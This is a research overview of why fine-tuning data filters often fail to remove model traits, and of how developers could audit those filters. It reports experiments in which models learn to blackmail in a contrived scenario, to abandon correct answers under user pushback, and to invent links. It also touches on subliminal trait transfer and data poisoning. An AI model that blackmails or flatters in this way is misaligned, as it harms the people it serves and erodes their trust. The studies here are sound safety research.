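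The study would also have had trouble detecting small effects. If each model gives 100 yes-or-no answers and a trait appears in about half of them, the difference between two models has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a shift from 50/50 to 57/43, like the one in the earlier arithmetic. It is good evidence that deleting a tenth of the data seldom removes a trait, but much weaker evidence that a biased filter leaves a nearly even split of opinions unchanged.

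### Why refusal was different

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Refusals did not increase, but the other six traits still appeared, although bold text and emotional validation were weaker. When they added the examples that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal, the model began to refuse again.

The model therefore seems to need examples of refusals to learn to refuse, but it can pick up a liberal lean from data that contains only programming exercises. So mistakes by a refusal detector are more likely to affect the trained model than comparable mistakes by a filter for political content.

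### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

Having found that SFT-only and production versions of Gemini behave alike on safety tests, Google DeepMind had good reason to try removing unwanted traits from the SFT data. Filtering often failed. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a way to find where such traits come from:

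1. Choose two training pipelines, one whose finished model has the trait and one whose finished model doesn't. The team used those of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3.
2. Take 10,000 random requests from the Olmo SFT data and collect two answers to each. QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1 wrote the original answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new ones.
3. Train one copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the original answers and another on the Gemini answers. If only the copy trained on Gemini answers has the trait, the answers must be the cause, because the requests and the starting model are identical.
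4. Pick a group of requests that might matter, swap the answers to those requests only, and train again.
5. For comparison, delete the same group of requests and train again.

The team studied three traits. Date confusion means the model doubts it is really 2026 when asked to summarize a document from that year. For blackmail, the team put the model in a contrived scenario where it could blackmail someone. For negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model it was wrong and rated how distressed its replies sounded.

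Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini answers, and largely disappeared when it trained on the original Olmo answers. The team then swapped the answers to 734 requests for which either answer mentioned a date:

| Source of answers to the 734 date requests | Source of the other answers | Date confusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Gemini | High |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | Low |
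| Gemini | Olmo data | High |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Low |
| Deleted | Gemini | High |
| Deleted | Olmo data | Low |

Replacing about 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the corresponding requests had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 requests (about 5% of the total) for which either answer involved role-play. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in this scenario because it tends to play along with a fictional role.

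Replacing an answer shows the model a different behavior, while deleting it leaves the model to generalize from everything else the same teacher wrote. This fits an earlier result from Cheruvu and colleagues, in which replacing toxic replies in conversations reduced toxicity far more than deleting them did.

Using Gemini's answers to 89 requests, less than 1% of the data, and the Olmo answers everywhere else increased blackmail. The requests came from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and at least one of the two answers to each was a refusal. The effect may not be specific to refusals, because nearly every group of Gemini answers the team tried had some effect on blackmail, and the measurements were noisy.

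Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other versions did, and was the least likely to act on it when it noticed. This suggests that weakness doesn't fully explain the result, though the Olmo answers may still have made the model somewhat worse at noticing the opportunity, which the finished Olmo model almost never noticed.

Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, reproduced the blackmail result with open models. The teacher, Google's Gemma 4, blackmailed in essentially every run of a similar scenario. The student, an already chat-trained NVIDIA model, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs. Fine-tuning it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 Olmo requests raised this to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play requests barely changed the rate (26.2%), while replacing Gemma's answers to those requests with another model's cut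 it to 8.7%. A smaller pretrained Qwen student did not pick up blackmail, so this kind of transfer depends on the student as well as the teacher.

### Why deleted traits come back

The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild examples of a trait, and the model generalizes from those. Conmy tested this with negative emotion, using Gemma 3 as the teacher and a pretrained Qwen model as the student. A judge deleted the 1,011 answers in which it found any negative emotion. Combining the verdicts of several judge runs nearly doubled the deletions, but the student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, with overlap between training runs. Stricter filtering doesn't seem to help much, though a judge can't rule out traces it can't recognize.

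Another candidate is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used a setup from Cloud and colleagues (2025). They trained a teacher model to prefer some animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect with ordinary prose. Training on paraphrases written by a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 percentage points, even when the content contradicted that preference.

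Cloud and colleagues found that this kind of transfer is mostly reliable when the teacher and student share a base model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different base models, as did the models in Conmy's experiments. The results weaken this explanation in its original form, but don't rule out hidden transfer between unrelated models.

Weckbecker and colleagues' experiments show why deleting whole examples can fail even when the data is certainly the cause. The signal was concentrated in a small share of the tokens, scattered across many number lists, and excluding individual tokens from training often worked better than deleting whole lists. For Olmo 3, attribution scores were almost useless for choosing which lists to delete, except when the animal was a dog.

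According to the persona selection model, training data also acts as evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be. A model that infers a character from coding answers might show that character's other traits, including its politics. This fits Rosser and Lee's coding experiment well. It also fits the gradual rise in date confusion as Google DeepMind increased the share of randomly chosen Gemini answers, although the team considers this only mild evidence.

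When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student stopped identifying as Gemma, but its replies were just as negative. This is evidence against the idea that the student learns from its data that it is Gemini or Gemma and then imitates what it read about that model in pretraining. The three traits Google DeepMind studied also responded differently to the same changes in data, so a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to control all of them. It is still plausible that many small cues together suggest a character to the student, but this is hard to test.

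Deletion may also leave gaps that the model fills with habits from pretraining. This can't be the main explanation for date confusion, because the result of deleting the date requests varied with the teacher that wrote the remaining answers, and pretraining alone would have produced the same result with any teacher. The same reasoning applies to blackmail. The explanation remains possible for negative emotion, which depended little on the teacher. Gemini 3 Flash was also clearly more negative than Olmo after both had trained on the same Olmo answers.

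Rosser and Lee favor an explanation based on mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens included instruction data and reasoning traces, some of it from a source that its developers reused for SFT. The model may therefore have learned an assistant's habits before SFT, and SFT may only have made them appear more consistently. When the researchers started the untuned model's reasoning with the word "Okay", its scores moved toward those of the fine-tuned model on most traits. A sizable gap remained for bold text and emotional validation, and refusal did not increase.

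They also fine-tuned a version of Olmo from before mid-training and repeated the deletions for two traits. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for emotional validation, which suggests that mid-training partly explains the Olmo results. It can't explain the Gemini results, where changing the teacher changed the trait in the same starting model. These explanations are compatible, and different traits may persist for different reasons. If a trait comes from mid-training, filtering only the SFT data is too late to prevent it.

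### Knowledge is easier to filter than traits

Deleting data works much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biology that could be used in weapons from the data. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a word list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training.

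The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text did not restore the unfiltered model's performance, and the filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filter limited what the models remembered, but they could still understand and use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

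Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They excluded individual medical tokens from training rather than whole documents. This filtering was more effective in larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

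Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. In contrast, the models that Longpre and colleagues pretrained on less toxic text became worse at recognizing toxicity.

Skills that draw on general ability may be harder to filter out than facts. Hacking, for example, is largely ordinary programming, which a developer would want to keep, so a capable model could probably work out much of the missing material.

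Facts are easier to filter than traits, probably because specific facts about a virus appear in relatively few documents and a model can't easily infer them from the rest. It can, however, infer a cautious or liberal manner from thousands of answers on other subjects. The size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference, since O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their documents, while Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25% of their examples.

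Timing probably matters too. The knowledge filters operated from the start of pretraining, while Rosser and Lee filtered only a small part of the data at the end of training. A fair comparison would require filtering a trait out of the data at every stage of training.

### The teacher's influence

The choice of teacher may affect a model's values more than the filter does if deleting every example that displays a trait does not remove it, but having another model write some of the answers does. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested the teacher's influence separately. They trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people to meet an operational goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to train students with different base models.

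The students then faced workplace scenarios in which they had to choose between reaching a goal and keeping people safe. These are the shares of scenarios in which they avoided the harm:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

All of this training data would pass a correctness check, and it contained no harmful requests or refusals for other filters to catch. The difference between the students remained when another model rewrote the answers, and it shrank but did not disappear when Tang and Yen excluded the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers' predictions differed. Even after general safety training with DPO, the students of the harm-accepting teacher were less careful than the students of the unmodified teacher.

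Tang and Yen created these teachers deliberately, so the gap is probably wider than it would be between two models a developer would seriously consider. The gap was much smaller when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and one student showed hardly any difference in that case. The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on whether students complied with openly harmful requests.

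Conmy's experiment on Chinese censorship used an unmodified teacher, Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Conmy trained a small pretrained Llama model on Qwen's answers to 20,000 Olmo requests, after deleting the only four answers that a classifier found to touch on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may contribute to the effect, so a broader filter might work better.

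Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma 3 lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. A rule against Chinese political values like the one on the Olmo list could therefore delete every offending answer and still leave much of the tendency intact. A few hundred good answers from another teacher model might largely correct it.

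Teachers also matter in preference optimization. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. For Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. In half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels produced 0.6%.

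Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation among the students. Filtering could not easily undo the effect, because the data contained no clear cases of an assistant giving in. Deleting up to 60,000 of the 260,000 examples, chosen by a method that had worked for other behaviors, made little difference.

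Developers can't always separate choosing a teacher from choosing a filter. For most of the remaining preference data, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on this part alone also made Olmo more sycophantic, though less than half as much as the full dataset did. Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models write better responses and also give in more often, so a judge that selects for quality tends to select the more sycophantic teachers. A scorer that ranks answers from several teachers could affect a model's values in the same way, by favoring one teacher's answers on every subject, including mathematics and code.

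## How often filters are audited, and what an audit would measure

A filter audit systematically checks what text a filter removes, whose text it is, and how removing it affects the trained model. Nobody knows how many developers run such audits, because companies can test filters without disclosing it and researchers can count only what developers publish. The two main attempts at a count cover pretraining filters and training data as a whole, so neither gives a figure for SFT filters.

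### Filters in 55 technical reports

Besides benchmarking seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and related papers on English-language models. They picked the models from six leaderboards, chosen to include older systems as well as recent chatbots. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "stereotype", and followed references to other papers that described the filtering. They found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data:

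- using only established sources, such as Wikipedia and books
- collecting pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted
- keeping documents that resemble a high-quality reference set
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other fixed rules
- lists of banned websites
- human involvement, for example in choosing which websites to collect
- the developer's own safety policy

An outsider learns very little from the last type. Google's report on the first Gemini models, for instance, mentions removing harmful content in line with the company's policies. Another ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude, are in a category for reports that mention no filtering strategy. That number slightly overstates the lack of disclosure, because two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, and their makers had no pretraining data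 to filter.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a decline in openness. Developers of early models such as BERT didn't consider harmful content. A second group filtered for it and published their methods, and most recent developers filter but don't publish their scripts or results. The examples make this decline plausible, but the paper doesn't give yearly figures to support it. Stranisci and Hardmeier credit a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models with starting the open period, yet C4, one of their main examples of openness, came out in 2020. The newest models in the survey date from 2024.

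They think developers lost interest in pretraining filters because they now rely on post-training to reduce harm. If so, more of the decisions that affect a model's values are now made in post-training, which the survey didn't cover.

### What companies disclose about data processing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. Three of these cover data processing, and measure whether a company discloses which methods it uses to turn the data it acquires into training data, what each method is for, and how it implements each one.

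IBM met all three indicators for data processing. Mistral and Midjourney met none, since they scored zero on all 34 indicators about how companies build their models. Anthropic also met none, because it earned at most three points on those 34 indicators, all for data acquisition. Subtracting the points that companies earned on the other indicators from their total on the 34 leaves about 13 of a possible 39 points for data processing, or about a third. This figure is approximate because Wan and colleagues write only that "roughly half" of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives. Companies averaged 31% for data acquisition and 15% for basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages.

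A low score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) doesn't show that a company failed to examine its filters. Six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney, didn't submit their own reports, so the researchers started from public information. Companies that did submit reports often disclosed things that outsiders couldn't have known. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

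The average total score fell from 58 to 41 over the same period. Part of that drop may come from a harder test, since the team introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged.

The index also omits NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, the two developers whose reports contain the most explicit value judgments about SFT filtering. NVIDIA declined to take part, and the researchers excluded nonprofits.

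A full score for data processing wouldn't show that a company had audited its filters. A developer could explain how it uses a toxicity classifier to remove abuse without ever checking which dialects or opinions the classifier removes.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't show how its training data was filtered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Some developers outside that group release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, published its model's weights, data and training code.

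### Developers who did check

Developers have examined some filters. The Olmo 3 developers published scripts and removal rates, the Dolma team tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects, and NVIDIA's internal audits of synthetic data led to its rule against nationalist content.

These are all partial audits. Olmo's removal rates don't show whether a filter favored one stance, NVIDIA didn't publish how often its filter was wrong, and the Dolma test covered web pages rather than instruction data.

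Companies probably run more audits than they publish. Google DeepMind's experiments with SFT filters are public because its interpretability team chose to post them, and other companies may have kept similar results private. The public record therefore supports the claim that published audits of SFT filters are rare, but it is not enough to determine how often developers run them.

### What the EU requires

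The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This took effect in August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to make companies more open about their data, and they aligned their indicators with the categories in the official template.

*Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 questions for grading these summaries, such as whether the developer filled in a field and whether the answer is clear and consistent with the rest of the document. The template has sections for each kind of source, including synthetic data, and a separate one on data processing.

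The public could learn more about filters from the summaries, particularly those from companies that have disclosed nothing so far. But a clear description of a filter doesn't show what errors it makes. Blankvoort and colleagues assume that what a developer writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself or somebody later shows it is wrong. That is reasonable for grading a document, but detecting a filter's bias requires running the filter on suitable text or examining what it removed.

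### An audit step by step

Here is how a developer could audit an SFT filter:

1. Keep every rejected example, with its score, the threshold, and the name and version of the filter that rejected it. If the filter picks the best of several responses, keep the others too.
2. Label all the candidates, kept and rejected, by topic, by stance, and by the dialect of the request. Compare the pass rates.
3. Have people read a sample from each group without telling them what the filter decided, and judge which examples it should have kept.
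4. Change one attribute of an example, such as the dialect of the request or the stance of the answer, and score it again.
5. Run a second filter on the same candidates and read the examples on which the two disagree.
6. Train the model with and without the filter.
7. Compare the values of the resulting models.

The first step in an audit is to set up a way to save rejected answers before filtering begins. This step is easy to miss, and by the time somebody wonders whether the filter removed harm-reduction advice, those answers may be gone.

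A gap in pass rates doesn't establish bias. The C4 word list removed more text about Western women than about Western men, and much of the difference seems to come from pornography. The third step separates such cases from mistakes by comparing examples of equal merit, which requires a written standard for what the filter should do. If reviewers still disagree, as they might about the naloxone answer, the developer should report the disagreement instead of hiding it by averaging their ratings.

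The labels in the second step shouldn't come from the model that does the filtering. If that model misclassifies a cautious answer as neutral when filtering, it may do the same when labeling stances, and the audit would miss the error.

Changing only one attribute of a request gives better evidence about the cause of a gap, but this is difficult in practice because automatic translation into a dialect can also make the request awkward. A useful check is to have the same software paraphrase the request in its original dialect. If the paraphrase lowers the score as much as the translation does, the dialect isn't causing the drop.

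Comparing two filters takes little effort and shows where the choice of filter matters. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, particularly if they come from the same developer or were trained on the same labels. The developer should also apply the second step to the whole chain of filters, as well as to each filter separately.

For the last two steps, the developer can use the design proposed earlier for testing a filter's threshold, including a control model trained on data from which topic-matched examples were removed at random.

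### How many examples an audit needs

Suppose a developer suspects that a filter passes 80% of the answers that take stance A and 75% of those that take stance B. The usual formula for the number of examples needed from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the filter treats both stances alike, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With pass rates of 0.80 and 0.75:

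n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

The developer therefore needs about 1,100 candidate answers of each stance, or 2,200 in total. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Pass rates of A and B | Share of A after filtering, from 50% | Candidates needed per stance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% and 60% | 57.1% | 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 53.3% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 51.6% | 1,100 |
| 80% and 78% | 50.6% | 6,500 |

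A gap that takes thousands of examples to detect barely changes the data mix, so a developer with a limited budget can reasonably ignore it unless several filters applied in sequence have gaps in the same direction.

Finding the examples may be harder than scoring them. If 5% of a dataset deals with contested questions, a random sample would need 44,000 examples to include 2,200 contested ones. Searching for the contested requests first and labeling only those takes less work. A developer who tests twenty topics separately needs 2,200 examples on each topic, and should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% significance threshold even if the filter is fair.

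An audit needs fewer requests if it compares two versions of each one. Suppose the developer translates requests into another dialect and rescores them, and 80% of the originals pass but only 75% of the translations do. If 6% of pairs pass only in the original dialect and 1% only in the translation, about 220 pairs would be enough to detect this difference, because most pairs get the same decision both times and add little noise.

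Retraining can't match this precision, because models vary too much from one training run to the next. A developer can measure a small bias in the data for a few hundred dollars and still have no practical way to find out whether it changed the model.

### Tools for tracing behavior to data

The interpretability company Goodfire has published two methods that could make the later steps cheaper. Both concern preference data, not SFT data.

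Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a fault in OLMo 2, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. The model refused requests such as one to write false information about a competitor after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request also contained a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

The method compares the model's internal activations on the two kinds of answer:

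1. Collect prompts that the model refused after SFT but answered after DPO.
2. Run both answers through the SFT model and subtract the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average difference over all the prompts represents the change in behavior.
3. Do the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected responses in every training pair.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the change in behavior.

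The highest-ranked pairs mostly rewarded a response that complied with a crude or explicit request over one that refused. The team then changed the data, ran DPO again from the same SFT model, and measured the rate of harmful answers on 120 prompts:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (8% of the data) | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
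| Remove all responses from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores for mathematics or instruction following, or make the model refuse more harmless requests. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Once the team had built the probe, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. These figures exclude the cost of retraining. When Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs, the gradient method and the LLM judge worked better than the probe.

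Filtering worked here, unlike in most of the experiments on SFT traits. This may be because the pairs responsible were easy to recognize, since one answer complied and the other refused. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the data contained no such clear cases, and deleting examples did little to reduce sycophancy. The result for the four source models also fits the evidence that the choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of examples.

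The ranking is itself a filter, and it involves value judgments. One of the five highest-ranked pairs rewarded a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some people would call harmful and others would call satire. One of the five lowest-ranked pairs rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, so a developer who removes only the top of the list keeps an example that teaches excessive caution. Before relying on such a tool, it would make sense to compare its removals by topic and stance, as for any other filter.

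Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tries to find problems in a preference dataset before training. It runs the dataset through a model whose internal concepts the researchers have already mapped, and records which concepts distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. For Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs behind recent Olmo models, Goodfire reports that its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned from DPO (an R² of 0.9).

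Models trained on the data learned some behaviors that a developer would be unlikely to test for. They praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change. They also gave more links when asked for resources on sensitive subjects, and manual checks found that almost all of these links were invented. One group of pairs taught models to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

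Finding these problems was easier than fixing them. Goodfire could restore the refusals that DPO had weakened, but its changes only partly reduced the invented links and didn't fully remove the flattery about physics. To check the method against a known fault, the team added mentions of goblins to some of the training responses. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions, and the team used the method to find the cause and remove the effect. A planted fault is probably easier to find than a slight lean in moral advice. Goodfire sells a platform based on this research, so independent tests would be valuable.

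The company plans to extend the method to SFT. Ordinary SFT data has no rejected responses to compare, but a developer who keeps what the filter removed would have some. If a scorer picked one of four answers to each request, comparing the chosen answer with the others might show which traits the scorer favors. This use would need its own test, since SFT doesn't train the model away from the rejected answers as DPO does.

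### Why audits are rare

Retraining costs money. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. One more SFT run would be a small part of that, but a proper comparison needs several versions of the data and several runs on each, and every run would be more expensive with a much larger model. The cost of retraining is therefore a better explanation for why developers skip the sixth step than for why they skip the second, which needs no training.

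Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete rejected text. Ten million responses of 20,000 characters each would take up about 200 gigabytes, which is trivial for an AI company. There can be good legal reasons to delete the text, when it contains personal data or illegal material or its license doesn't allow the developer to keep it, but the developer could still keep the labels and scores.

Secrecy explains why developers don't *publish* audits. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that disclosing its training data and how it acquires the data could help people poison it by planting harmful text for a model to learn from. Someone who knew a filter's rules could write text to get past them. This is a serious concern for web pages and conversations with users, but less so for responses from the developer's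 own teacher model. A table of pass rates by dialect or topic would also reveal much less than the filter's rules and thresholds.

Lawsuits and competition also discourage openness. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases give companies a reason to hide what they trained on. But IBM met every indicator about how it built its model, so disclosure is possible despite these pressures. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high on these indicators as the others, possibly because business customers ask more questions about training data than consumers do.

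If an audit shows that a filter removes one side's answers more often than the other's, the developer has to decide whether to correct the imbalance, and some people will see either choice as political.

### Whether testing the finished model is enough

A developer might reasonably skip auditing the filters and test only the finished model. Users interact only with the model, so a biased filter that doesn't affect it does them no harm. Rosser and Lee found that deleting a quarter of the SFT examples left most traits in place, so an audit of the data could flag a bias that has no practical effect. It could also miss the main cause of a bias, since a teacher model can pass on its values through answers that no filter would flag. Testing the finished model covers every cause at once and is much cheaper than retraining.

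If a developer can do only one of the two, this argument seems right to me. Its main weakness is that a test only detects what somebody thought to test for. General sycophancy tests missed the flattery about physics, and hardly anyone would write a test for fan fiction about dead fish. A test also needs a baseline. If a model recommends naloxone in 30% of relevant answers, that figure alone doesn't show whether a filter lowered the rate from 50% or the teacher rarely gave that advice.

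If the filter removed good answers, the developer can restore them, provided it kept them, but if the teacher never wrote them, the developer needs another teacher. Finding the problem early also helps, since later preference optimization may not correct it.

A developer can also use pass rates to improve the test of the finished model, by writing more questions about the subjects that lost the largest share of their examples. If a toxicity filter removed 1% of the coding requests and 20% of the requests about drug use, the developer should prioritize questions about drug use.
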